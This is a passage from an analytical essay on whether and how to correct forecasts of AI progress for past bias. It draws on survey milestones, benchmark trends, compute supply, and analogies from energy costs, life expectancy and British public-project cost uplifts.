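In mathematics both surveys were too cautious, and the 2016 survey was wrong by decades. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Axiom Math's system solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the best student scored 110 points out of 120, so eight problems, worth 80 points, would not have won. Anyone looking for biased domains in early 2023 would have missed mathematics, because AI had reached neither milestone and neither forecast date had passed.

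Robotics has caught up. A humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor won a robot half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, beating the human world record (Associated Press, 2026). That pace is just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than anyone has run that distance. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) notes that organisers had mapped the course in advance and that the robot had a crew of handlers. If the run counts, the 2016 forecast got the year right and the 2022 forecast was six years too late.

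For laundry, humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) gives the success rate of a Sunday Robotics home robot. A success rate doesn't quite show that the robot folds as well as a person. Even if it is enough to count as reaching the milestone, the milestone came about five years later than the 2016 forecast, but slightly earlier than the 2022 one.

In 2023, robots seemed to lag behind expectations. Moving the 2022 robotics dates later for that reason would have made both of these forecasts worse. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a test of everyday chores says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

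The surveyed researchers had already moved many of their dates later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares 18 tasks across the surveys and finds that for 15 of them, the 2022 and 2023 forecasts gave later dates than the 2016 forecasts. Asterisk calculates that a typical date slipped by three years between 2016 and 2022, as if respondents were partly repeating a number of years that sounded reasonable. A correction based on the 2016 answers would not suit the later ones, even for the same tasks.

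### Why scorers disagreed

Some of the disagreement is about whether AI has reached a milestone. Asterisk counts the high-school history essay milestone as reached in 2023, exactly on time, while Rethink Priorities counts it as unmet because it found no AI-written essay with high marks. Rethink Priorities first marked the StarCraft milestone as reached, then reversed this after deciding that "the best human players" meant the very best, not just professionals. An earlier check, *Atari early*, treated an Atari milestone with a median date of 2026 as already reached, but both later scorers marked it as unmet. Scorers also have to decide how to judge whether a milestone is "feasible", since a lab may be able to reach one that it never attempts or announces.

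The survey also asked about each milestone in two ways. Half the respondents gave the year by which AI would have a certain chance of reaching it, and half gave the chance that AI would reach it by a certain year. The second wording led to later dates. Asterisk used answers to the first wording, which put the history essay in 2023, while Grace and colleagues averaged the two and got 2026. The forecast was therefore either exactly right or three years too late, depending on which figure is used. For bigger questions, wording changes the forecast more than any plausible correction would. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every occupation until 2116.

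A forecasting score also depends on which questions it covers. One analysis gave the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset, and that the score on all 64 settled yes-or-no questions was 0.207. It calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on questions like these. The 64 questions covered laws, company strategy and export bans as well as AI's abilities, so a good overall score would not show that the benchmark forecasts were sound.

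### Partial pooling

A compromise between one correction and many is partial pooling. It starts with each domain's own average error and draws it towards the average for all domains, more strongly where there are few results. This is a form of shrinkage in which the overall average takes the place of the prior value:

domain correction = overall average + share × (domain average − overall average)

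The share follows the ordinary shrinkage formula, except that the prior spread is replaced by the domain spread, which is how much the true biases vary across domains.

Suppose a panel has forecast when AI will reach various milestones, and we measure its errors in waiting time on the log scale. The average error over all domains is −0.2, so milestones have arrived somewhat earlier than forecast. Benchmarks have 20 results averaging −0.6, and robotics has two averaging +0.4. The spread between domains is 0.3, and the spread of errors within a domain is 0.8. The table shows how a new forecast of ten years would be corrected in each domain.

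| | Benchmarks | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 20 | 2 |
| One correction for all domains | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |
| Separate corrections | 5.5 years | 14.9 years |
| Share of the domain's difference kept | 74% | 22% |
| Partial pooling | 6.1 years | 9.3 years |

The benchmark forecast stays close to what its own record suggests. The robotics forecast is slightly shorter than ten years, even though both robotics milestones were late, because two results are weak evidence that robotics differs from other domains. A domain with no results, like mathematics in early 2023, would get the overall corrected forecast of 8.2 years.

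The 20 benchmark results may not be independent. If one advance in language models produced many of them, and together they are only as informative as three independent results, the share falls to 30% and the forecast becomes 7.3 years. The domain spread is even harder to estimate, because there are only five domains to estimate it from. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 would change the robotics forecast from 9.3 years to 12.2.

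Partial pooling also assumes that errors in one domain are evidence about errors in the others. That is reasonable for benchmarks and robotics, because both depend on what AI systems can do and similar models now control many robots. It is much less reasonable for public concern, which can stay flat while AI improves quickly, so a forecaster should leave public concern out of the pool and shrink its correction towards zero instead. Adoption is somewhere in between. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, when forecasting human-level AI, so errors in their answers are poor evidence about how soon businesses will use it.

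### Can a computer check the answer?

Many people now divide AI tasks by whether a computer can check the result. A program can run code against tests or verify a formal proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without asking a person to judge each one. No program can check in the same way whether a research plan is wise or a party went well. If forecasters have underestimated progress only on checkable tasks, they should raise their forecasts only for those tasks.

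AI is much better at some tasks than others. Redwood Research estimated in 2026 that AI could handle far longer software tasks when the results were easy to check, and METR's staff reviewed tests designed by AI and found none of them useful. But how much to correct a forecast depends on how far results differ from forecasts. If forecasters expect AI to be bad at planning weddings and it is, their forecasts don't need correcting.

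Cotra's forecasts for 2026 provide a small test of the errors themselves. In January she chose five kinds of task, and for each she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood in mid-August.

| | Given an 80% chance | Given a 20% chance |
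|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest Olympiad problem: done | Paper for a top journal: arguably done |
| Playing games | Pokémon at a ten-year-old's level: done | *Slay the Spire 2* at a top player's level: not done |
| Designing games | Two-hour visual novel: probably possible | Excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-standard short film: not done |
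| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

Cotra judged AI to be well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in the two game categories, and roughly on track in video and logistics. This mostly fits the proposed division, although game design, which is open-ended, was also slightly ahead. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, so even her open-ended tasks are more clearly defined than most office work. Her forecasts were not far off overall. About four of the ten tasks were done or nearly done, and a calibrated forecaster would expect five by the end of December.

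Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper shows that software can check only part of some tasks. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct, but not that the paper explains it well. Several people told Cotra that AI agents still couldn't write up their results well enough for a top journal, so she counts the forecast as beaten only "in spirit".

Older forecasts don't fit this division well. StarCraft, Atari and Angry Birds all have automatic scores, yet AI was behind the 2016 survey's forecasts on all three. It was ahead of the forecast for giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, even though no program can mark those answers. The milestones' rules explain part of this, since one Atari milestone allowed only 20 minutes of practice, which ruled out learning from millions of attempts. Language models had learned to answer open-ended questions from the huge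 amount of text that people had already written. Automatic checking seems to help most when the system can also practise without limit.

There are also few scored forecasts about open-ended work, because someone has to judge each result. The lack of large underpredictions there could mean that forecasters did well or only that few people wrote questions. For now, the evidence supports a larger upward correction for checkable tasks than for open-ended ones, but it doesn't support lowering forecasts for open-ended work.

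### Choosing the domains in advance

Anyone who sorts forecasts into domains after seeing the results can find biases that aren't there. Suppose forecasters are unbiased in all five domains and each domain has six independent questions. In any one domain, there is a 22% chance that at least five of the six results fall on the same side of the median forecast. The chance that this happens in at least one domain is 71%. Someone who can also redraw the domains, for example by moving Atari from "games" to "learning from little data", will find a pattern almost every time.

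Prieto's four types are fairly safe from this criticism, because they follow obvious differences in what the questions measured. The split between language and games in the 2016 survey is more doubtful, since scorers described it only after they knew which milestones AI had reached. The idea that checkable tasks are special also became popular after AI had done unexpectedly well on them. Both ideas need testing on forecasts that played no part in forming them.

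LEAP's design makes such a test possible. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about robotics, the economic effects of AI, and AI research and development in separate survey waves, so the questions are labeled by subject before the results are known. Some questions fit two labels, such as a coding benchmark in a wave on AI research. When it publishes each forecast, the institute could settle these cases by assigning the question to one domain and recording whether a computer can check the answer.

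## Will the conditions behind the past surprises last?

Rapid progress makes forecasts too low only if forecasters expected slower progress. Their error is the actual change minus the expected change, so they can be accurate even when progress speeds up and can still guess too low when it slows down. The table shows invented cases, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on this index rose about 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and has risen about 14 points a year since.

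| | Expected rise in a year | Actual rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters miss an acceleration | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Progress slows, but forecasters still expect the old rate | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Progress speeds up, as forecasters expect | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Forecasters expect an acceleration that doesn't come | 20 | 14 | −6 |

Forecasters extrapolating from real scores could have erred in either direction within a single year. In April 2025 the record was 147, set by OpenAI's o3. A forecaster who assumed the old rate of 6 points a year would have predicted 153 for April 2026, while one who extended the line from the first reasoning models to o3 would have predicted 165. The record in mid-April 2026 was 158.6. Progress had been almost twice as fast as the old rate, so the first forecast would have been nearly 6 points too low, but the second would still have been about 6 points too high.

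### Computing power

Many forecasters in 2022 underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Spending has since grown greatly, but the supply of chips is growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales figures.

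Anyone who cut their capability forecasts in line with chip sales would have been badly wrong, because the ECI sped up just as chip growth slowed. Companies take time to install chips and train models on them, so part of the 2023 chip surge probably raised capabilities later. Chips have also improved in ways that a count of arithmetic operations doesn't capture. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

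The leading developers' computing power is also growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. That can continue only while they take a larger share of the world's chips. If the leading developers together held a third of all AI computing power and quadrupled their holdings each year while the total grew 2.6-fold, their share would be 51% after one year and 79% after two, and in the third year they would need more computing power than exists. Epoch AI concludes that scaling can continue only if the total build-out accelerates, which would take dramatic economic changes because capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

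Money, power and memory are all limits on growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency blames slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment for holding back growth. Agents need a lot of memory because they keep long records of their work, and Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to affect them first. Prices for the best models would rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones.

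Forecasts of spending and chip supply are less likely to be far too low now than they were in 2022. Another tenfold increase would bring capital spending to around $10 trillion a year, roughly a twelfth of the world economy, so anyone who extends the recent growth for several years runs a serious risk of predicting too much. If computing power ran short, forecasts of how widely people use agents would turn out too high before benchmark records were affected, because a developer can set a record with a small part of its computing power.

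### The capability trend

Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI, fitted to record scores up to June 2026, reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% interval from about 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which is at the top of that interval and 6 points above the trend line. Those 6 points are equal to about five months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied Fable 5.2's score.

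Two months earlier, the best score was 162.5, almost 3 points below the trend line, because no model had set a record between June and the start of September. A forecaster who used the trend would have looked slightly too optimistic in September and clearly too pessimistic in November. Records come in jumps, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treat Fable's score as a single data point on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. The tie with GPT-6.2 Astra makes a measurement fluke less likely, but rival companies use similar chips and methods, so the two scores are not independent.

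Trend breaks have been a bigger problem for extrapolation than jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress, tested each curve on results from the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Two separate lines best described the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other.

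But the two-line description works only if the forecaster already knows a break has happened. A single straight line from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the record in June 2025 would have predicted an ECI of 157 a year later, more than 5 points too low. Even with hindsight, the size of the break is uncertain. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%, but finds that METR's time horizons accelerated by only 40%, in October 2024. Several curves that keep getting steeper also did well on the six-month tests. They imply very different scores a few years from now, which is a reason to make long-range forecasts wide.

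The fourth measure, WeirdML, didn't accelerate. It gives models five attempts to write working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. It has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. If the next acceleration comes from the same kind of training, forecasters who extend old trends will again underestimate progress in those subjects but may be about right elsewhere.

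### AI's contribution to AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, progress could keep exceeding even forecasts that extend the latest trend. The trend already includes whatever help AI has given so far, so this effect would make those forecasts too low only if AI's help grew. If extra help made progress 30% faster throughout 2027, the ECI would rise by about 18 points instead of 14. A trend forecast would then be 4 points too low, within the normal scatter. If progress doubled in speed, the forecast would be 14 points too low, an error obvious without a statistical test.

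The evidence from Google is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

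On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. By that definition, both statements can be true, because AI could be doing a large share of the work that keeps progress at its usual pace. Releases could also come faster without faster progress if each model improves less on the last. The October report is better evidence about the overall pace because it addressed that question directly, but it can't rule out a change in the following weeks.

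AI could write most of the code and still speed up research only modestly. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time, running experiments takes 50%, and everything else takes 20%. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 73% as long, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Making coding a hundred times faster would hardly help further, because the experiments and other work would still take as long as before.

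Better choices of experiment would help more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If a lab achieved the same gain on its own experiments, the imaginary project would take 45% of its original time, a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

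Eight tasks are a small sample, and a lab's own researchers may choose experiments better than recruited experts do. The trend is more striking than the level, with AI's efficiency on these tasks doubling about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that pace would make it 16 times as efficient as it is now, but it would be unsafe to assume the pace will hold. According to Epoch AI, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A year of that growth would multiply spending by about 4,000, so it must slow soon. Spending also measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much more they discover.

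These results, together with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, are the best reason to expect forecasters who rely on past trends to keep underpredicting. They are a weaker reason to raise forecasts that already include this feedback, as the AI Futures Project's model does.

### Benchmarks near their ceilings

Scores on benchmarks such as MATH started low, which left forecasters far more room to underpredict than to overpredict. Near the maximum score, the reverse is true. A forecast of 95% can't be more than 5 points too low, even if the forecaster is as biased as before.

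The average error in the first year of the Hypermind contest was 0.58 in log-odds. When a forecaster with that error predicts 50%, the typical result is 64%, a miss of 14 points. When the same forecaster predicts 95%, the typical result is 97%, a miss of only 2 points. Averaging the misses in points would make the forecaster appear to have improved a great deal, even though only the benchmark had changed.

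The real ceiling may also be below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys. Epoch AI's work on WeirdML rescales each score to allow for both guessing and the highest score that is possible in practice:

rescaled score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

On a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25% and faulty questions limit the best score to 95%, a score of 88% is 90% of the way from guessing to the maximum. A forecast of 97% on this test will be too high, however fast AI improves. Forecasters who keep raising their numbers to allow for surprises will be the first to predict scores above such limits.

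Ceilings affect other measures too. Epoch AI found that American adults had a success rate of about 71% at identifying pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made. With image generators from 2025 or later, the rate fell to 54%, barely better than the 50% that guessing would give. The next generation of image models can therefore hardly surprise anyone on this test, though it might on a harder one. A combined index such as the ECI avoids part of the problem because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but few benchmarks can be used to compare models released several years apart.

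### Models that developers hold back

Most forecasting questions depend on published scores. If developers hold back their best models for longer, published progress will slow and forecasts will start to look too high, even if AI keeps improving at the same pace.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it makes little difference to someone extending the trend, because the past scores include the same delay, but a growing delay makes the forecast too high. Suppose developers' best models improve by 14 ECI points a year, and the delay rises from two months to six over a year. The public record then rises by only about 9 points, so a forecast based on the trend is about 5 points too high. If the developers later return to a two-month delay, the record catches up and the same method gives a forecast that is too low.

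Limited releases make forecasts harder to score. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model 53 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google was then offering Argon only to selected users, so the score would count for a question about the best result by any AI system but not for one about publicly available models. In this case both questions had the same answer because Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra.

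Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. METR measured its time horizon, but Epoch AI's September data for the ECI do not include it, which may have affected how accurate forecasts appeared. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, which set an ECI record of 162.5. If Mythos Preview was about as capable, the best model in early April was already near 162, while the record on the index was 158.6. A roughly correct forecast of 162 for that date would then have appeared more than 3 points too high.

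Forecasters can write questions that specify which models count, and ask separately about internal models when companies are willing to disclose those models' scores. Otherwise, a panel may conclude that it no longer underestimates AI progress when companies have only become more cautious about releasing models.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Governments or companies could also slow AI development itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors verify the figures, and then move most of that power from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its successors.

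If companies adopted such a plan, forecasts that ignored the possibility would turn out too high. But a proposal alone shouldn't change today's forecasts much. A 20% chance of a one-year delay moves the expected date later by about two and a half months. Some forecasters also make their dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. A slowdown would leave those forecasts unscored, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the forecasters had overestimated the technology.

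Rules that restrict how businesses use AI would have a narrower effect. They could make forecasts of revenue or adoption too high while benchmark scores stayed on trend. A panel would need separate records for each measure to notice this.

### Signs that the old bias is fading

Some forecasters have already caught up with the trend. Cotra's January forecast for the ECI was within a point of the year-end value on Epoch AI's trend line, whereas LEAP's panel seemed to be using an outdated trend for time horizons. Underestimation could therefore disappear among people who follow the measurements closely but persist among those who don't.

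One way to detect this before results arrive is to compare a panel's median with a simple extrapolation from the data available on the same day. Epoch AI's line reaches about 184 at the end of 2027. A panel that forecasts 178 in January expects progress from Fable's 174 to slow by more than half, and its members should be able to give reasons. If they cite the chip supply or a likely slowdown in releases, the low forecast may be sound. If they only think 184 looks too high, they are probably repeating the mistake of the panels that underestimated MATH.

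The ECI record in mid-2027 will help explain the scores of late 2026. If it is about 177, the index will have returned to its old trend, and Fable 5.2 just reached its score early. A record of about 183 would fit a one-off jump followed by the usual 14 points a year. A record well above 183 would point to a real acceleration, and forecasts that extended the old trend would again be too low.

Results should also start to fall on both sides of forecasters' medians. If a panel is unbiased, at least seven of eight independent results will exceed its medians only about 3.5% of the time. The results need to come from different subjects and from benchmarks where scores can still rise, since a ceiling on scores could also produce the balance. It would be especially informative if milestones began to arrive later than their median dates without a delayed release or deliberate slowdown to explain it.

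## What happened when forecasts in other fields kept missing in one direction?

AI has mostly beaten the forecasts made since 2021, but it fell far short of some famous forecasts from the 1960s. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Correcting for the recent errors would move forecasts earlier, but correcting for the older ones would move them later, so forecasters have to decide which errors are relevant before they adjust.

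In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, after 39 years, or 3.9 times as long as predicted. Stretching Simon's twenty-year forecast by the same factor gives 2043, close to the 2047 that LEAP's superforecasters now give for artificial general intelligence. But in 2022 the same factor would have stretched Lifland's forecast for Olympiad gold from 11 years to 43, and AI won gold in three.

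One miss is a poor basis for a correction, and people still quote the 1960s predictions mainly because they failed. The recent record is much more relevant to next year's benchmark scores, because similar systems and methods will produce them. The 1960s record is more relevant to forecasts of machines that can do everything, because those forecasts still go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated.

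### Long-range technology forecasts

A large sample of old technology forecasts might show which way such forecasts usually miss. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for one for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead (Mullins, 2018). Muehlhauser concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

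Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else that existed in 2000, would count. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check, such as one from 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. Hardly any of the forecasts came with probabilities, so we couldn't tell whether the forecasters were biased even if we could score every forecast.

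Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) revisits a more comparable list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had experts grade the list in 2002, they judged about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. If "very likely" meant about 80%, Kahn and Wiener were about right on computing and expected too much in other fields. This is one list by two authors, but it is some evidence against moving AI forecasts later just because people tend to overestimate new technology.

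### Energy costs

Energy forecasts are easier to score, because a watt of solar capacity means much the same thing from one decade to the next. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from two simple models: Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time, and Wright's law, in which they fall as people build more of the technology. The models' medians were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs more often.

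Meng and colleagues found that all the methods they compared, including expert forecasts and trend extrapolation, underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies. Trend extrapolation had smaller errors than the experts did, but it was still biased in the same direction. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and market forces. AI forecasters who extended the trend from before reasoning models had a similar problem.

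Solar power is the best-known case. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Most energy models kept overestimating its future cost, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. For many years, lowering solar cost forecasts to allow for past errors would have made them more accurate.

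Forecasts of American nuclear power costs had the opposite bias. They were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015) in *How predictable is technological progress?* Tripling each forecast would have worked well. A single correction for all energy technologies would have worked badly, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in clean technology. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their median forecasts for 2024 with the results for green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) and for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

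| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A participant who had concluded from solar power that forecasters underestimate clean technology might have cut the superforecasters' forecast of hydrogen's cost by a third, to $3. The actual cost would then have been 2.5 times the forecast instead of 1.7 times. One reason to doubt the comparison with solar was that factories had made huge numbers of nearly identical panels, whereas few carbon-capture plants existed. *The structure of technological learning* also shows that equally defensible models of how costs fall give very different forecasts for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water.

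Domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both clean technology and AI. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from a tendency to expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

Another option is to ask experts about a technology's design, which they can judge better than its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method where experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customising they need. Researchers then match these ratings to how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In tests on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. In AI, experts might similarly judge whether a computer can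 check a task, but there are far fewer past cases to match their judgments to.

### Using past errors to set the range

Farmer and Lafond used past errors to decide how wide a forecast should be, without shifting it in either direction. They collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they picked a past date, took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and projected it forward. They repeated this for every possible date, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years to compare with actual costs.

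Their basic model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by the technology's average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecaster estimates the average rate from *m* yearly changes. The typical error of a forecast *t* years ahead is then:

typical error = *K* × √(*t* + *t*² / *m*)

The *t* under the square root comes from future shocks, and *t*²/*m* comes from error in measuring the trend. The table uses shocks of 0.1 on the log scale, or about 10% a year. The actual cost should be within the given factor of the forecast in about two-thirds of cases.

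| Years ahead | Trend from 5 years of data | Trend from 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.78 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. The current ECI trend began in September 2024. If AI scores behave like technology costs, error in measuring that trend will be the larger source of uncertainty in forecasts for early 2029 onwards. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. By their fitted line, yearly shocks are about 0.1 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year, and about 0.4 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5. Both results support wide ranges for long-term AI forecasts.

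Farmer and Lafond's method starts from the latest value, not from a line fitted through all the data. They found that this was more accurate on average for costs, especially over short periods. For the ECI, the method adds the usual progress to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 instead of to the 168 on Epoch AI's trend line, which raises the forecast for the end of 2027 from 184 to 190. Because benchmark records come in jumps, a forecast between 184 and 190 may be better.

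Hindsight weakens the evidence for the method. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether its costs had clearly fallen, so they dropped nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between different models offers little reassurance.

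### Life expectancy

Life-expectancy forecasts show how a well-supported correction can fail. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that average life expectancy could not exceed about 65 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed that figure. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel recounted this in 2002 and found that women's life expectancy in whichever country ranked highest had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly announced limits that some country soon exceeded. Official forecasters in many rich countries also expected gains to slow, and for decades their forecasts were too low.

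Then gains did slow in several countries. British men's life expectancy rose from about 71 years in the early 1980s to almost 79 around 2011, then rose only about 0.7 years over the next seven years. In the United States, life expectancy fell between 2014 and 2017.

Suppose that in 2011 a British actuary expected gains in male life expectancy to slow to half their recent pace, which would have added 0.9 years by 2018. Because earlier forecasts had been too low, a colleague raised this one to the full pace, or 1.8 years. The original forecast would have been 0.2 years too high, and the raised one 1.1 years too high.

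Judging the correction by that forecast alone would be unfair. If it had removed an error of 0.9 years in each of four earlier periods and added an error of the same size in the fifth, it would still have helped overall. It hurts people who adopt it late, after waiting for the record to become convincing. Corrections to American inflation forecasts also hurt late adopters.

### Britain's uplifts for public projects

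The British government has adjusted cost and time forecasts for public projects upward for more than twenty years. Planners tend to underestimate costs and delays, partly because they are optimistic and partly because a low estimate helps a project win approval. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, requires them to add a percentage, or uplift, to their estimates for what it calls optimism bias. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells departments to set the uplift using the average error in past forecasts for similar projects. Departments without such records can use standard figures.

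The standard uplifts for construction and equipment costs in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* come from a 2002 review of large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

| Type of project | Starting uplift | Target by contract award |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
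| Equipment and software development | 200% | 10% |

The starting uplift is the average past overrun, measured from a fairly early stage of approval called the outline business case. Planners should reduce it only as they deal with known causes of overruns, such as an incomplete business case or a complex design, and an independent reviewer should check the evidence. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* works through a £100 million civil engineering project with a 66% uplift, which brings the total to £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The basic cost rises to £110 million, the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the new total is £146 million.

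AI forecasters could use the same rule. In the AI Digest's survey, for example, an outdated starting figure caused about half of the miss on revenue. Organisers who supply current figures in a new survey should correct only for the other half, a factor of about 1.4.

### Did the uplifts work?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the best evidence. It covers 39 large British transport projects approved after the Treasury introduced the rule in 2003. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% for the 50 earlier projects in Mott MacDonald's review. Of the newer projects, 62% finished within budget, above the government's target of 50%. In the United States, where planners did not use such uplifts, 53% of 68 transport projects finished within budget, below the target of 70%.

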